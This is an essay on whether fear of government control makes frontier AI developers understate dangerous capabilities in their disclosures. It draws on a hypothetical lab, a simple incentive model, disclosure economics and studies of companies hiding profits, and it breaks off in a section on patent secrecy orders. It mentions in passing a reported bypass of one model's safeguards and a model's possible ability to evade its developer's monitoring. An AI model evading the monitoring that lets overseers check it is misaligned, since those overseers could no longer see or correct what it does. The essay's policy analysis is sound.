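# Does warning about dangerous AI capabilities invite state seizure and discourage honest disclosure?

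## What developers report and what a government can do in response

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused the model or nobody could control it. The usual example is finding and exploiting flaws in software. A warning is a developer's disclosure, public or private, that its model has such a capability. Governments depend on warnings because the developer usually finds out first. But a warning can also lead a government to act against the developer. Officials may ask for access to the model, delay its release, restrict its sale, impose secrecy or take over the company. "State control" covers all of these measures, and "seizure" means taking ownership or operating control of a model or a company. A developer that fears state control has a motive for understatement, which means reporting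 less than it knows or could have found out. In 2026, the United States government began to restrict models from leading developers, which made it a practical question how strong that motive is and whether rules could remove it.

A hypothetical laboratory, Larkfield, is five weeks from launching a new model. Its security team gives the model forty programs with known flaws and an hour on each, and the model breaks into four. The previous model did about as well, so the result raises no concern. Then an engineer adds a debugging tool, allows two days per program and keeps the best of ten attempts, and the model breaks into twenty-six. Larkfield can publish the second result or only the first, which is accurate but understates what the model can do. It can tell an official now or wait until launch. It can also quietly decide that the two-day test costs too much to run on the next model. The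 official might help get the flaws fixed or might ask Larkfield not to launch, and the founders can't know which.

### How a laboratory finds a dangerous capability

The gap between four and twenty-six comes from elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. They can write better instructions, supply software tools, allow more time and attempts, or train the model further on the task. A test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a failure may only mean that the testers stopped early. A company can therefore understate a capability by testing less, without reporting anything false.

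Timing also matters, because a report that arrives on launch day may be months late. New abilities can surprise even the people who train the model, and some of the danger comes before launch. A spy could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or an employee could misuse the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compared how often three companies' safety policies called for new tests. OpenAI's called for them whenever "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's whenever it increased fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it increased sixfold.

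### Where the reports go

The most visible channel is the system card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the tests it ran and their results. The developer chooses the tests, writes the card and decides when to publish it. Some developers also rate their models on their own scales, and a high rating serves as a warning. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cyber capability, which OpenAI says requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

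Private briefings leave a much smaller public record. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review for very capable models. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a model that meets certain benchmarks, which may stay classified, becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer then works with the government and "select trusted partners" on security. Officials can have access to the model for up to 30 days before release, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the framework that sets the terms. Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" while it discussed a release with officials. He did not list them, so an outsider cannot tell from his account whether OpenAI told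 the government more or less than it told the public.

The federal government briefly required AI developers to report on their models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers had to notify the government of training plans, explain how they would limit hazards and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require any specific test, or a report when a particular capability appeared. A company that had not tested for a capability therefore had no results for it to report. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, recalled in the podcast *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* that the laboratories had not known the requirement was coming and "weren't all thrilled about it". President Trump revoked the order in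 January 2025. California has since adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use.

Outside testers also assess what models can do, so the account doesn't come entirely from the developer. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with laboratories and tests models before release. Private evaluators do similar work. All of them rely on the developer for access and time, and eliciting a model's capabilities takes a lot of both.

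Officials sometimes learn about a model's risks from someone other than its developer. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, alerted US officials in June 2026 to a possible way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Larkfield's founders would also have to consider that keeping quiet might not stop officials from finding out.

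### From early access to ownership

The table lists how the government could respond if Larkfield makes the call, roughly from the mildest response to the strongest. The order is only approximate, since a badly timed export order could cost a company more than a government shareholding would.

| Form of state control | Legal source | What triggers it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Executive order of June 2026; voluntary | The model meets a capability benchmark | Sole knowledge of its model before launch |
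| Requested delay | None | Officials worry about what they see | Sales, and some of its lead over rivals |
| Export licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | The Commerce Department sees a security risk in foreign access | Foreign customers, and access for foreign staff |
| Procurement ban | Supply-chain statutes, such as section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code | An agency head finds a supply-chain risk | Government contracts, and perhaps contractors' business |
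| Secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951; Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | A sensitive patent application, or nuclear weapons information | Freedom to publish, patent or sell |
| Compelled production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The President finds the work necessary for national defence | Choice of customers and of what to do first |
| Ownership | A new Act of Congress, or a negotiated purchase of shares | A crisis, or the failure of milder measures | Profits, control or the whole company |

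Early access and delay involve no legal compulsion, but in practice early access leads to delay. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Leicht argues that once security officials hold a model for four weeks, someone will brief them about a frightening feature. They can then delay the release without forbidding it, by taking longer over the tests and calling back on Monday instead of Friday. Developers go along, in his account, partly because they fear what the administration would do if they refused and partly because their own results alarm them. He says OpenAI held back its 5.6 series of models for a while after officials told it to. If Leicht is right, developers are legally free to refuse, but the word "voluntary" overstates how much choice they have.

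US export law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a licence requirement can apply to a laboratory's own foreign engineers as well as its foreign sales. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without a public rule-making. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reported that when Anthropic received an export directive in June 2026, it suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulties of compliance.

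In the best-known procurement ban, the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought guarantees that nobody would use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). The ban did not start with a warning, so a developer can face state control for refusing a customer as well as for disclosing a danger, and evidence about one does not apply directly to the other.

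In the same dispute, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War with heavy industry in mind. Title I lets the President require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before its other work. Wilful refusal is a crime. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so applying it to a model that can break into banks or power grids would take little reinterpretation. Title VII separately allows the government to collect information from industry, and this power was the basis for the 2023 filing requirement.

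Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the allocation power might let the government direct scarce computing resources to its own project, which would effectively ban private training at the frontier without the government having to buy any companies. She adds that lawyers contest whether this would work, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts. Jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, argues that a priority order suits a product that already exists. He finds it much less clear that the Act lets officials order a new one, such as a version of the model that no longer refuses certain military tasks, when nobody can specify in advance what the training should produce. Even so, he guesses that a determined government would find a way.

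Government ownership has the weakest basis in existing law. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Older statutes let the President take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote them for factories, and it is unclear how they would apply to model weights and a research staff. In 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority. Even a lawful seizure would be a taking, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. Buying shares by agreement avoids most of these legal problems. The Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the President showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories, as the Cairo Review article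 notes.

### Why ordinary classification stops at the laboratory door

Secrecy is a hard case because the United States government cannot classify whatever it finds dangerous. Under section 1.1 of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. The White House text of the 1995 order that preceded Obama's defines "control" narrowly, as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. Larkfield's test results originate with Larkfield, so power over the company does not count as control of the results.

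Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the product revealed classified information that the researcher had already received. This limit exists because an executive order generally governs how executive agencies manage their own work, and employees who break it face reprimands or dismissal, as the handbook *Security Classification of Information* explains. A private researcher with no clearance and no government contract is not subject to the classification system.

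Congress has therefore had to pass special statutes to keep private ideas secret. One allows secrecy orders on patent applications. Another makes certain nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues this rule may well apply to AI models. Neither statute covers a general ability to find software flaws. A new law letting officials classify AI research would raise constitutional questions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment might protect some model algorithms or outputs but would not rule out regulation, and that due process would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

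Still, cooperating with the government can make information about a developer's models classifiable, which may limit what the developer can tell everyone else. Work that a laboratory does for the government under contract meets the test of section 1.1, and so does whatever officials write about a model after examining it. If Larkfield's staff accept clearances to see a classified benchmark, they can no longer publish a result that would reveal it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

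### The fears as people have voiced them

The best-known statement of the fear comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a December 2024 podcast interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he described meetings that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had with senior White House staff in May 2024. He said they objected that nobody can restrict math, and officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War, removing them from the research community, and would do the same to the math behind AI if it had to.

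Horowitz gave his own account to AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He recalled arguing that regulating models means outlawing mathematics, and one official replying, "Yes, we can do that", and citing nuclear physics in the 1940s as the precedent. This is narrower than Andreessen's story. Nuclear physics is the one field where the law did impose such secrecy, and Horowitz admitted that he did not know what had stayed classified. The two accounts are similar enough that someone in the room probably drew the comparison. However, both come from partners in a firm that invests in AI and opposed the administration's policy, and neither man named the official. The nuclear precedent also rests on an Act of Congress, so the official was not describing a power that the President already had.

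Other people have responded to a different claim of Andreessen's, that the officials planned to confine AI to two or three large companies under government control. Buchanan, who remembered meeting him once, said that they had discussed start-ups and competition, and pointed to the administration's record of encouraging both. Altman said on the same podcast that he did not think the claim was true, as Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported. Neither was answering a question about physics. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded "True" to Andreessen's account of an attempted takeover, according to *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from the partisan site MRC Free Speech America. Sacks is an ally of Andreessen's, and his reply endorses the account without adding a second witness.

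By then the argument had turned to nationalisation, and it still drew on the nuclear comparison. Andreessen had made that comparison in March 2024, when he called OpenAI's security the equivalent of Swiss cheese (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). Two years later the technology analyst Ben Thompson used it against the developers, in a conversation that Andreessen's firm republished as a16z's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Limits of Private Power*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly likened AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson said on The a16z Show that anyone who does so must think through what would happen if a private company developed such weapons. In that case, he said, the state is "going to have an interest in you".

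The Cairo Review article applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model, which the company withheld from the public because of its hacking ability and gave only to selected organisations. The article argues that a laboratory that does this has "conceded the central premise behind state control". It predicts that the state will advance in stages, from reporting and evaluation, through conditions on training and release, to classified development and priority for government work. Outright nationalisation would come only after those measures had failed or in a crisis. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the article interprets as contingency planning.

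Jhallard doubts that the last stage would deliver what the government wanted. In his imagined escalation, senior researchers leave, investors become alarmed, product cycles slow, and officials end up in charge of a company that has fallen behind the frontier. That prospect gives a prudent government a reason to stop before the last stage, though a frightened one might go ahead anyway. Leicht questions whether every developer would resist. People who believe they are close to superintelligence may be relieved to hand over some of the responsibility, and a company that partly welcomes state control has less reason to hide what it has built.

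The Cairo Review article lists four developments that could push Washington towards the later stages. A developer's reports have little to do with two of them, military dependence on the models and a shock from a rival such as China, but they bear directly on the other two. One is a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, especially if the laboratory itself admits that general release would be unsafe. The other is a loss of visibility, where officials learn of a jump in capability too late or cannot evaluate it for themselves. If Larkfield reports all twenty-six break-ins, it admits the danger, but if it reports only four and officials later discover the other twenty-two, they learn that they cannot see what it is building.

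## How the fear of state control changes what a firm reports

Larkfield can give a warning by reporting twenty-six break-ins or understate the problem by reporting only four, and its founders can compare the consequences. Let L be the company's loss from state control, whether that means a delayed launch, fewer customers or a change of owner. Let p1 be the chance of state control if Larkfield gives a warning, and p0 the chance if it understates. A warning also brings a benefit, B, since officials may help fix the flaws and customers may trust the company more. If Larkfield understates, there is a chance, d, that somebody detects it and the company pays a penalty, F.

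A warning is therefore worth B − p1L to Larkfield, and understatement is worth −p0L − dF. The warning pays if it is worth at least as much as the understatement, which gives the condition

B + dF ≥ (p1 − p0)L

The right-hand side is the expected loss that the warning adds, which depends on the difference between p1 and p0, not on p1 alone. Suppose a government is so alarmed about AI that it will probably restrict Larkfield's model whatever the company reports, with p1 at 0.60 and p0 at 0.59. If L is $2 billion, the warning adds an expected loss of only $20 million. With a calmer government, where p1 is 0.15 and p0 is 0.05, restriction is much less likely, but the warning adds an expected loss of $200 million. Larkfield therefore has less reason to hide anything from the alarmed government, even though that government is more likely to restrict its model.

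The table uses invented figures to show how large a penalty would have to be to make honesty more profitable. B is $50 million in every row.

| Case | p1 | p0 | L | d | Loss added by the warning | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer government | 0.15 | 0.05 | $2 billion | 0.1 | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Officials would probably learn anyway | 0.15 | 0.13 | $2 billion | 0.1 | $40 million | None |
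| Better detection | 0.15 | 0.05 | $2 billion | 0.2 | $200 million | $750 million |
| Milder state control | 0.15 | 0.05 | $1 billion | 0.1 | $100 million | $500 million |

With the calmer government, B covers $50 million of the $200 million added loss, and the expected penalty has to cover the other $150 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine has to be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the $1 million per violation that California's SB 53 allows. Halving the loss from state control would reduce the necessary fine to $500 million, because B would then cover half of the added loss instead of a quarter. Doubling the chance of detection would reduce it only to $750 million.

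If officials would probably learn about the capability anyway, Larkfield should warn them even if no penalty exists. Suppose that officials who know about the capability impose state control 15 per cent of the time, however they found out. If they have a one-in-three chance of finding out without Larkfield's help, p0 is 0.05, and if they have an 87 per cent chance, p0 is 0.13. Reports from third parties, such as Amazon's reported alert about Fable 5, raise p0. Officials may also react more harshly if Larkfield hid the capability. If they would then impose control 45 per cent of the time, a one-in-three chance of finding out raises p0 to 0.15, and the warning adds no loss. To impose the penalty, though, officials would also need evidence of what Larkfield knew, so d can be much lower than the chance that they learn about the capability.

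Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the founders will act on their own guesses. A story like Andreessen's, about officials prepared to classify the mathematics of AI, can raise a founder's estimate of p1 whether or not it is accurate. The condition also treats every dollar of loss equally, but founders who would hate to lose their company may put L well above its market value, and no court can collect a fine larger than the company's assets. The harm that a hidden capability could do to everyone else affects the founders' decision only if they care about it or expect to pay for it.

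### When silence counts as bad news

Officials might not need penalties if they could treat a missing report as an admission. Grossman (1981) worked out the logic in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller whose box could hold anything from zero to a hundred apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but may not lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, he does best to tell them the exact number. Economists call this result unravelling, because each seller who speaks up makes buyers think worse of those who stay silent.

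Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. His main example is a salesman and a buyer, but he also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator. If the buyer always acts in his own interest given what he hears, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the decision. The proof assumes that communication is free and that the buyer can detect any withholding. As Milgrom points out, the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

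A developer that fears state control wants officials to believe its model is weak. If unravelling worked, developers of harmless models would prove to officials that their models were harmless, and officials would assume the worst about any developer that offered no proof. Larkfield would then gain nothing by keeping quiet about the twenty-six.

However, capability tests cannot easily provide this kind of proof. Grossman's seller can show that a box holds at least six apples by counting them out, but a developer would have to show that its model can break into at most four programs, and a test result is only a lower bound. If an official assumed the worst consistent with Larkfield's report of four, they would assume that the model could break into all forty. They would have to assume the same about a developer whose model really could break into only four, and about Larkfield if it reported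 twenty-six. Because the official would treat every developer alike, none would have a reason to report more. A developer can narrow the range of possibilities by documenting how hard it tried to get the model to break into the programs, or by letting outsiders try, but both take time and money.

The economist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure costs can stop the unravelling. To adapt Grossman's example, suppose that every number of apples from zero to a hundred is equally likely, and that proving the count costs the seller the value of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than twenty will keep quiet, so buyers expect a silent seller's box to hold ten apples on average and pay for ten. A seller with exactly twenty ends up with the value of ten apples whether he proves the count or not. Buyers can no longer tell an empty box from a box of nineteen. A developer's disclosure costs include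 the engineers who run the tests and what rivals learn from the report.

Unravelling also fails if the seller may not know what is in the box. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) introduced this idea to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. Suppose that half of all sellers have never looked inside their boxes and cannot prove that they haven't. A silent seller may then have a good box, so buyers will pay him for about 41 apples. Any seller who has counted fewer than 41 does better by pretending not to have looked. If nine sellers in ten have counted, the figure falls to about 24, because buyers have less reason to believe that a silent seller hasn't looked.

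Dye later found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received any information. An official who knew that Larkfield had run a two-day test, but not the result, could ask why the system card mentions only the one-hour result.

### Why a developer might prefer not to test

A developer can also choose not to test for dangerous capabilities, and a duty to report can make that choice more attractive. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and suppress bad ones. Consumers think somewhat less of a silent firm, but they don't assume the worst, because it may never have looked. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has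 to publish whatever it finds, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay to get it.

The same thing can happen at Larkfield. Suppose the government sets a fine high enough that the company will report whatever it finds, and the founders see an even chance that the two-day test will reveal a danger. Under the calmer government, finding the danger and warning about it would leave Larkfield $250 million worse off ($300 million in expected losses from state control minus the $50 million benefit). If the danger exists and Larkfield never runs the test, its expected loss is $100 million, and it owes no fine because it has hidden no result. At even odds, Larkfield's expected loss is therefore $125 million if it runs the test and $50 million if it doesn't, so testing costs it $75 million on top of the engineers' time. The fine stops Larkfield from hiding a result, but it also gives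 the founders a reason not to run the test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because firms test more and therefore publish more good news. That argument is weak for dangerous capabilities, because a government mainly wants to hear the bad news, which firms in the model never volunteer. The model's warning that mandatory disclosure reduces testing applies much better to dangerous capabilities.

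A government can try to solve the problem by requiring tests, but it has to specify which ones. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle manufacturers, which must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A rule requiring Larkfield's one-hour test would also leave some things untested, and Larkfield's engineers would know much more about them than the regulator would.

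Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, added an inspector who detects hidden problems with some probability and fines the firm for concealing them. They had drug trials in mind, where companies have suppressed unfavourable results. Stricter enforcement in their model leads firms to hide fewer results but also to run fewer tests. Better inspection also makes the public more confident about a silent firm when inspectors find nothing, which raises the reward for undetected concealment. The condition for Larkfield leaves out this effect, so better detection allows a smaller fine in the Larkfield table, while in their model it can require a larger one.

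Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best fine may be lower than the largest possible one, because a test that a firm reports selectively can be better than no test. This counts against relying on a huge fine to make up for weak detection, even though the first row of the table might seem to support doing so. They also found that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored, so their work doesn't support leaving disclosure unenforced.

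### Customers want to hear about the same capability

Customers may pay for the same ability that alarms officials. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software will pay for a model that can break into twenty-six out of forty programs. If publishing that result would bring Larkfield $150 million in extra profit, B rises from $50 million to $200 million, and the company will give the warning even without the threat of a penalty. With a larger reward, it might even exaggerate.

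This works best when officials and customers see the same report. A developer that briefs officials in private could give them the one-hour result and show customers a much more impressive demonstration. This is risky because officials can watch demonstrations too, which raises p0. But a sales pitch rarely includes test conditions and success rates, so the two accounts could differ widely without contradicting each other.

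Other dangerous capabilities have few legitimate buyers. Hardly anyone would buy a model for its ability to evade its developer's monitoring, and a company that sells research software has little reason to advertise that its product could help someone make a pathogen. Developers also have little commercial reason to report on models they keep for their own use. If the commercial incentive works as the condition suggests, officials should worry less about firms understating the hacking ability of products on sale and more about firms understating capabilities that nobody is trying to sell.

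### The forms understatement takes

The table lists Larkfield's options for understatement, roughly in order of how much the company would know about the capability it failed to report.

| Form | What Larkfield would do | What Larkfield would know |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Never try the model on this kind of task | That the capability is possible |
| Weak test | Allow one hour per program and no debugging tool | That more effort might find more |
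| Restricted version | Test the model only with its safeguards on, although a thief could remove them | That the underlying model can probably do more |
| Internal use | Put the model to work inside the company and publish no system card | Whatever its own staff have noticed |
| Delay | Give officials the two-day result on launch day | The full result, for five weeks |
| Vague report | Rate the model below a danger threshold that the company defined itself, and give no figures | The full result |
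| Selective report | Publish the four break-ins and leave out the twenty-six | The full result |
| False statement | Tell officials that no test broke into more than four programs | The full result |

A law against false statements covers only the last of these, and perhaps some selective reports. A penalty for hiding known results would also cover delay and vagueness, if someone could prove what the company knew and when. Neither would do much about missing or weak tests, which can also have innocent explanations. An outsider who saw only the one-hour result could not tell whether the company stopped there to save money or to avoid bad news.

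A developer that keeps a model internal gives up sales, which makes that choice less attractive. A laboratory that mainly wants the model to speed up its own research loses less, and it could go for months without a launch, the event to which many reports are tied. California partly addresses this gap by requiring summaries of risk from internal use, although a summary can also be vague.

### Companies that wanted officials to see less profit

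The best evidence that companies understate their results to influence officials comes from accounting, where researchers have years of published figures. Managers have some freedom over when to record income and expenses. A manufacturer that expects some customers not to pay can record a large expense for bad debts this year, which lowers its reported profit although no cash has moved. Accountants call such entries accruals. Some follow automatically from the size of a business, and others depend on the managers' judgement.

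Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied US producers that wanted protection from foreign competition. To get it, they had to convince the US International Trade Commission that imports were hurting them, and low profits helped their case. Jones estimated what each company's accruals should have been, given how they had moved with its sales and equipment in earlier years, and attributed the rest to the managers' discretion. In the year the commission completed its investigation, these discretionary accruals reduced reported income by more than she would otherwise have expected.

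Jones' producers wanted help from the government, whereas Larkfield wants to be left alone, but in both cases the company gains if officials underestimate its strength. The managers apparently used discretion that accounting rules gave them, so the result is better evidence that developers would run weak tests and report selectively than that they would lie outright. A developer probably has more discretion than those managers did, since there is no common standard for elicitation and no auditor has to sign its system card. However, accruals tend to reverse, so profit that a manufacturer moves out of this year's accounts usually turns up in a later year, and the understatement does it little harm. A developer that hides a dangerous capability may face serious consequences if someone uses it.

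Companies under antitrust investigation are closer to Larkfield's position, because they fear a penalty. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* found that companies had lower discretionary accruals in the years they were under investigation than in other years, while a control group of uninvestigated companies showed no change over the same periods. The control group makes it less likely that a general downturn explains the result. But the investigated companies already had the government's attention, and they were adjusting the size of a figure they had to publish anyway. Larkfield can decide whether the government hears about the capability at all.

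Godsell, Welker and Zhang's *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* found that European companies seeking protection against foreign goods sold at unfairly low prices understated their earnings less when they were also raising money from investors or lenders, who want to see strong results. Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff* adds that understatement was greater among private companies than public ones, which have a share price to protect. Frontier laboratories often need to raise large sums, which should push them towards showing what their models can do. But they can brief investors privately, whereas a company seeking a tariff has one set of accounts that everyone can read.

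Oil companies had a problem much like Larkfield's during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990. Gasoline prices rose quickly, and the companies expected profits that would please shareholders but could provoke politicians. Han and Wang (1998), in *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies*, found that the companies that stood to gain from the crisis used accruals to reduce their reported quarterly earnings. They also delayed good earnings news, which companies usually release early.

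The change in timing is especially relevant to AI, because a developer can also delay disclosure without saying anything untrue. But politicians in 1990 could guess from prices at filling stations what was happening to oil companies' profits. Officials have no comparable public measure of what an unreleased model can do, so a developer may be able to hide a capability more easily than an oil company can hide a windfall. The oil companies' motive is also in some doubt. When oil prices rose again during the Arab Spring, small producers accounted for most of the unusual income-decreasing accruals, although politicians pay less attention to them than to large companies. These producers may simply have wanted to smooth their income between quarters.

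### When the state might take the business

Unlike these studies, *The Resource Curse* (Durnev and Guriev, 2008) directly examines companies' fear of losing their business to the government. It argues that companies in countries with weak property rights hide their profits to avoid expropriation, which here includes bribes, confiscatory taxes and outright seizure. Investors then find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, so money goes to the wrong places and the economy grows more slowly.

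Durnev and Guriev's model has the same two audiences as Larkfield, investors and the government, and both see the same information. A government that sees a profit of π can take a share x of it, at a cost to itself of x²/(2P), where P is higher if profits are easier to take. Its best choice is x = Pπ, so the company loses Pπ², and reporting twice as much profit means losing four times as much money. But if the company hides the profit, investors will pay less for its shares. In the equilibrium they analyse, the less profitable companies hide their earnings, while the most profitable ones disclose despite the risk, because they lose the most when investors mistake them for ordinary companies. When property rights are weaker, fewer companies disclose.

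Durnev and Guriev tested these predictions on 72 industries in 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. They could not observe hidden profits, so they built an index of opacity from companies' accounts, how their shares traded and how much company-specific information their share prices contained. To identify the industries most exposed to a greedy government, they measured how closely each industry's profits followed the price of oil, on the theory that governments find it easier to take a windfall than profits that depend on a manager's skill. They calculated this measure from US data and left the United States out of the main tests.

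Industries that depended more on oil prices were less transparent in countries with more predatory governments, and the effect was stronger when oil prices were high. In a simpler comparison, oil and gas companies were more opaque than other companies in 26 of 31 countries. The difference tended to be larger where the government was more predatory, with a correlation of 0.42, but predation accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between countries. Differences in accounting practice or in the oil business itself could explain much of the rest. The main tests are more persuasive because they compare industries within the same country and allow for lasting differences between industries. *Resource Curse*, a later version of the work by Durnev and Guriev, reached a similar conclusion with more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries.

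Durnev and Guriev's best-known case is Yukos, once Russia's largest and most transparent oil company. After its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, opened its ownership and management to scrutiny, its market value rose fifteen-fold in less than four years. The state then took the company and imprisoned him. The official charges concerned tax fraud, and Khodorkovsky also had political ambitions, so openness was at most one of the causes. But other companies had to guess the reason and decide what to disclose based on that guess. Durnev and Guriev cite research showing that share prices reacted worse to the affair at more transparent Russian companies. William Browder, who ran a large investment fund in Russia, said that the threat of nationalisation was "forcing companies to go backward with their corporate governance".

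Other studies have tested whether transparent companies attract more trouble, meaning whether p1 is higher than p0. *The Dark Side of Disclosure*, a World Bank study of more than 70,000 companies in 121 countries, found that companies with audited accounts had slightly less difficulty raising money but reported significantly more obstacles from corruption. The net effect on their growth was negative. Audited companies may differ from others in ways that also attract corrupt officials, such as being larger or better known, so the audits may not have caused all of the trouble.

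In this research, the effects of transparency depend heavily on the quality of a country's institutions. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (2017) describes the risk of expropriation as an important obstacle to better corporate governance, but reports that a country's institutions affect how much a company loses by being transparent. Using data on 59 industries in 69 countries, Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov's *Property Rights Protection, Corporate Transparency, and Growth* (2009) found that transparency helps companies invest and grow where property rights are secure, but can increase the risk of expropriation where they are not. The United States has courts that can block a seizure and a constitution that requires payment for one, so its companies should have much less reason to hide information than Russian oil companies had.

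Oil companies are also easier to take over than AI laboratories. A government that seizes an oil field still has the oil after the managers leave. In Durnev and Guriev's model, P is low for high-technology industries because much of their value lies in employees, whom nobody can expropriate. Jhallard similarly expects that senior researchers would leave a nationalised AI laboratory. But a government that had the model weights could keep using a finished model without the people who trained it, at least until rivals produced a better one.

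For Larkfield, the studies of expropriation are weak evidence about outright seizure and provide little evidence about milder forms of state control. An export licence or a delayed launch can cost the company a great deal, even if the government doesn't have to run a laboratory or keep its engineers. A secrecy order works similarly, because it lets an inventor keep an idea but bars him from publishing or selling it. The US patent system has issued such orders since long before AI developers had capabilities to report.

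## Patent secrecy orders

Suppose Larkfield wants to patent the debugging tool that helped its model break into twenty-six programs. A US patent would give the company the exclusive right to the tool for a limited time. In return, Larkfield would have to describe the tool well enough for a skilled engineer to build and use it, and the Patent Office would normally publish the description. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop publication, withhold the patent and forbid Larkfield to tell outsiders how the tool works. Applying for a patent therefore carries a risk similar to that of warning about a dangerous capability.

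Congress first authorised secrecy orders during the First World War and revived them in 1940. As Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and expose the inventions they covered, so Congress passed a law that also allowed them in peacetime.

### From filing to order

The Patent Office screens every application. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2020) describes how examiners with security clearances search for inventions that match a list of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. The current list is classified, so Larkfield couldn't check whether its tool was on it. The 1971 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists obtained through a freedom of information request, covered inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical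 weapons.

If an application matches the list and the government has no property interest in the invention, the office refers it to the defence agencies that might want it kept secret. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025). In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations complained that this standard was looser than the one for classifying government documents, which required a reasonable expectation of damage. It also found that the heads of defence agencies had delegated the decision far down the ranks.

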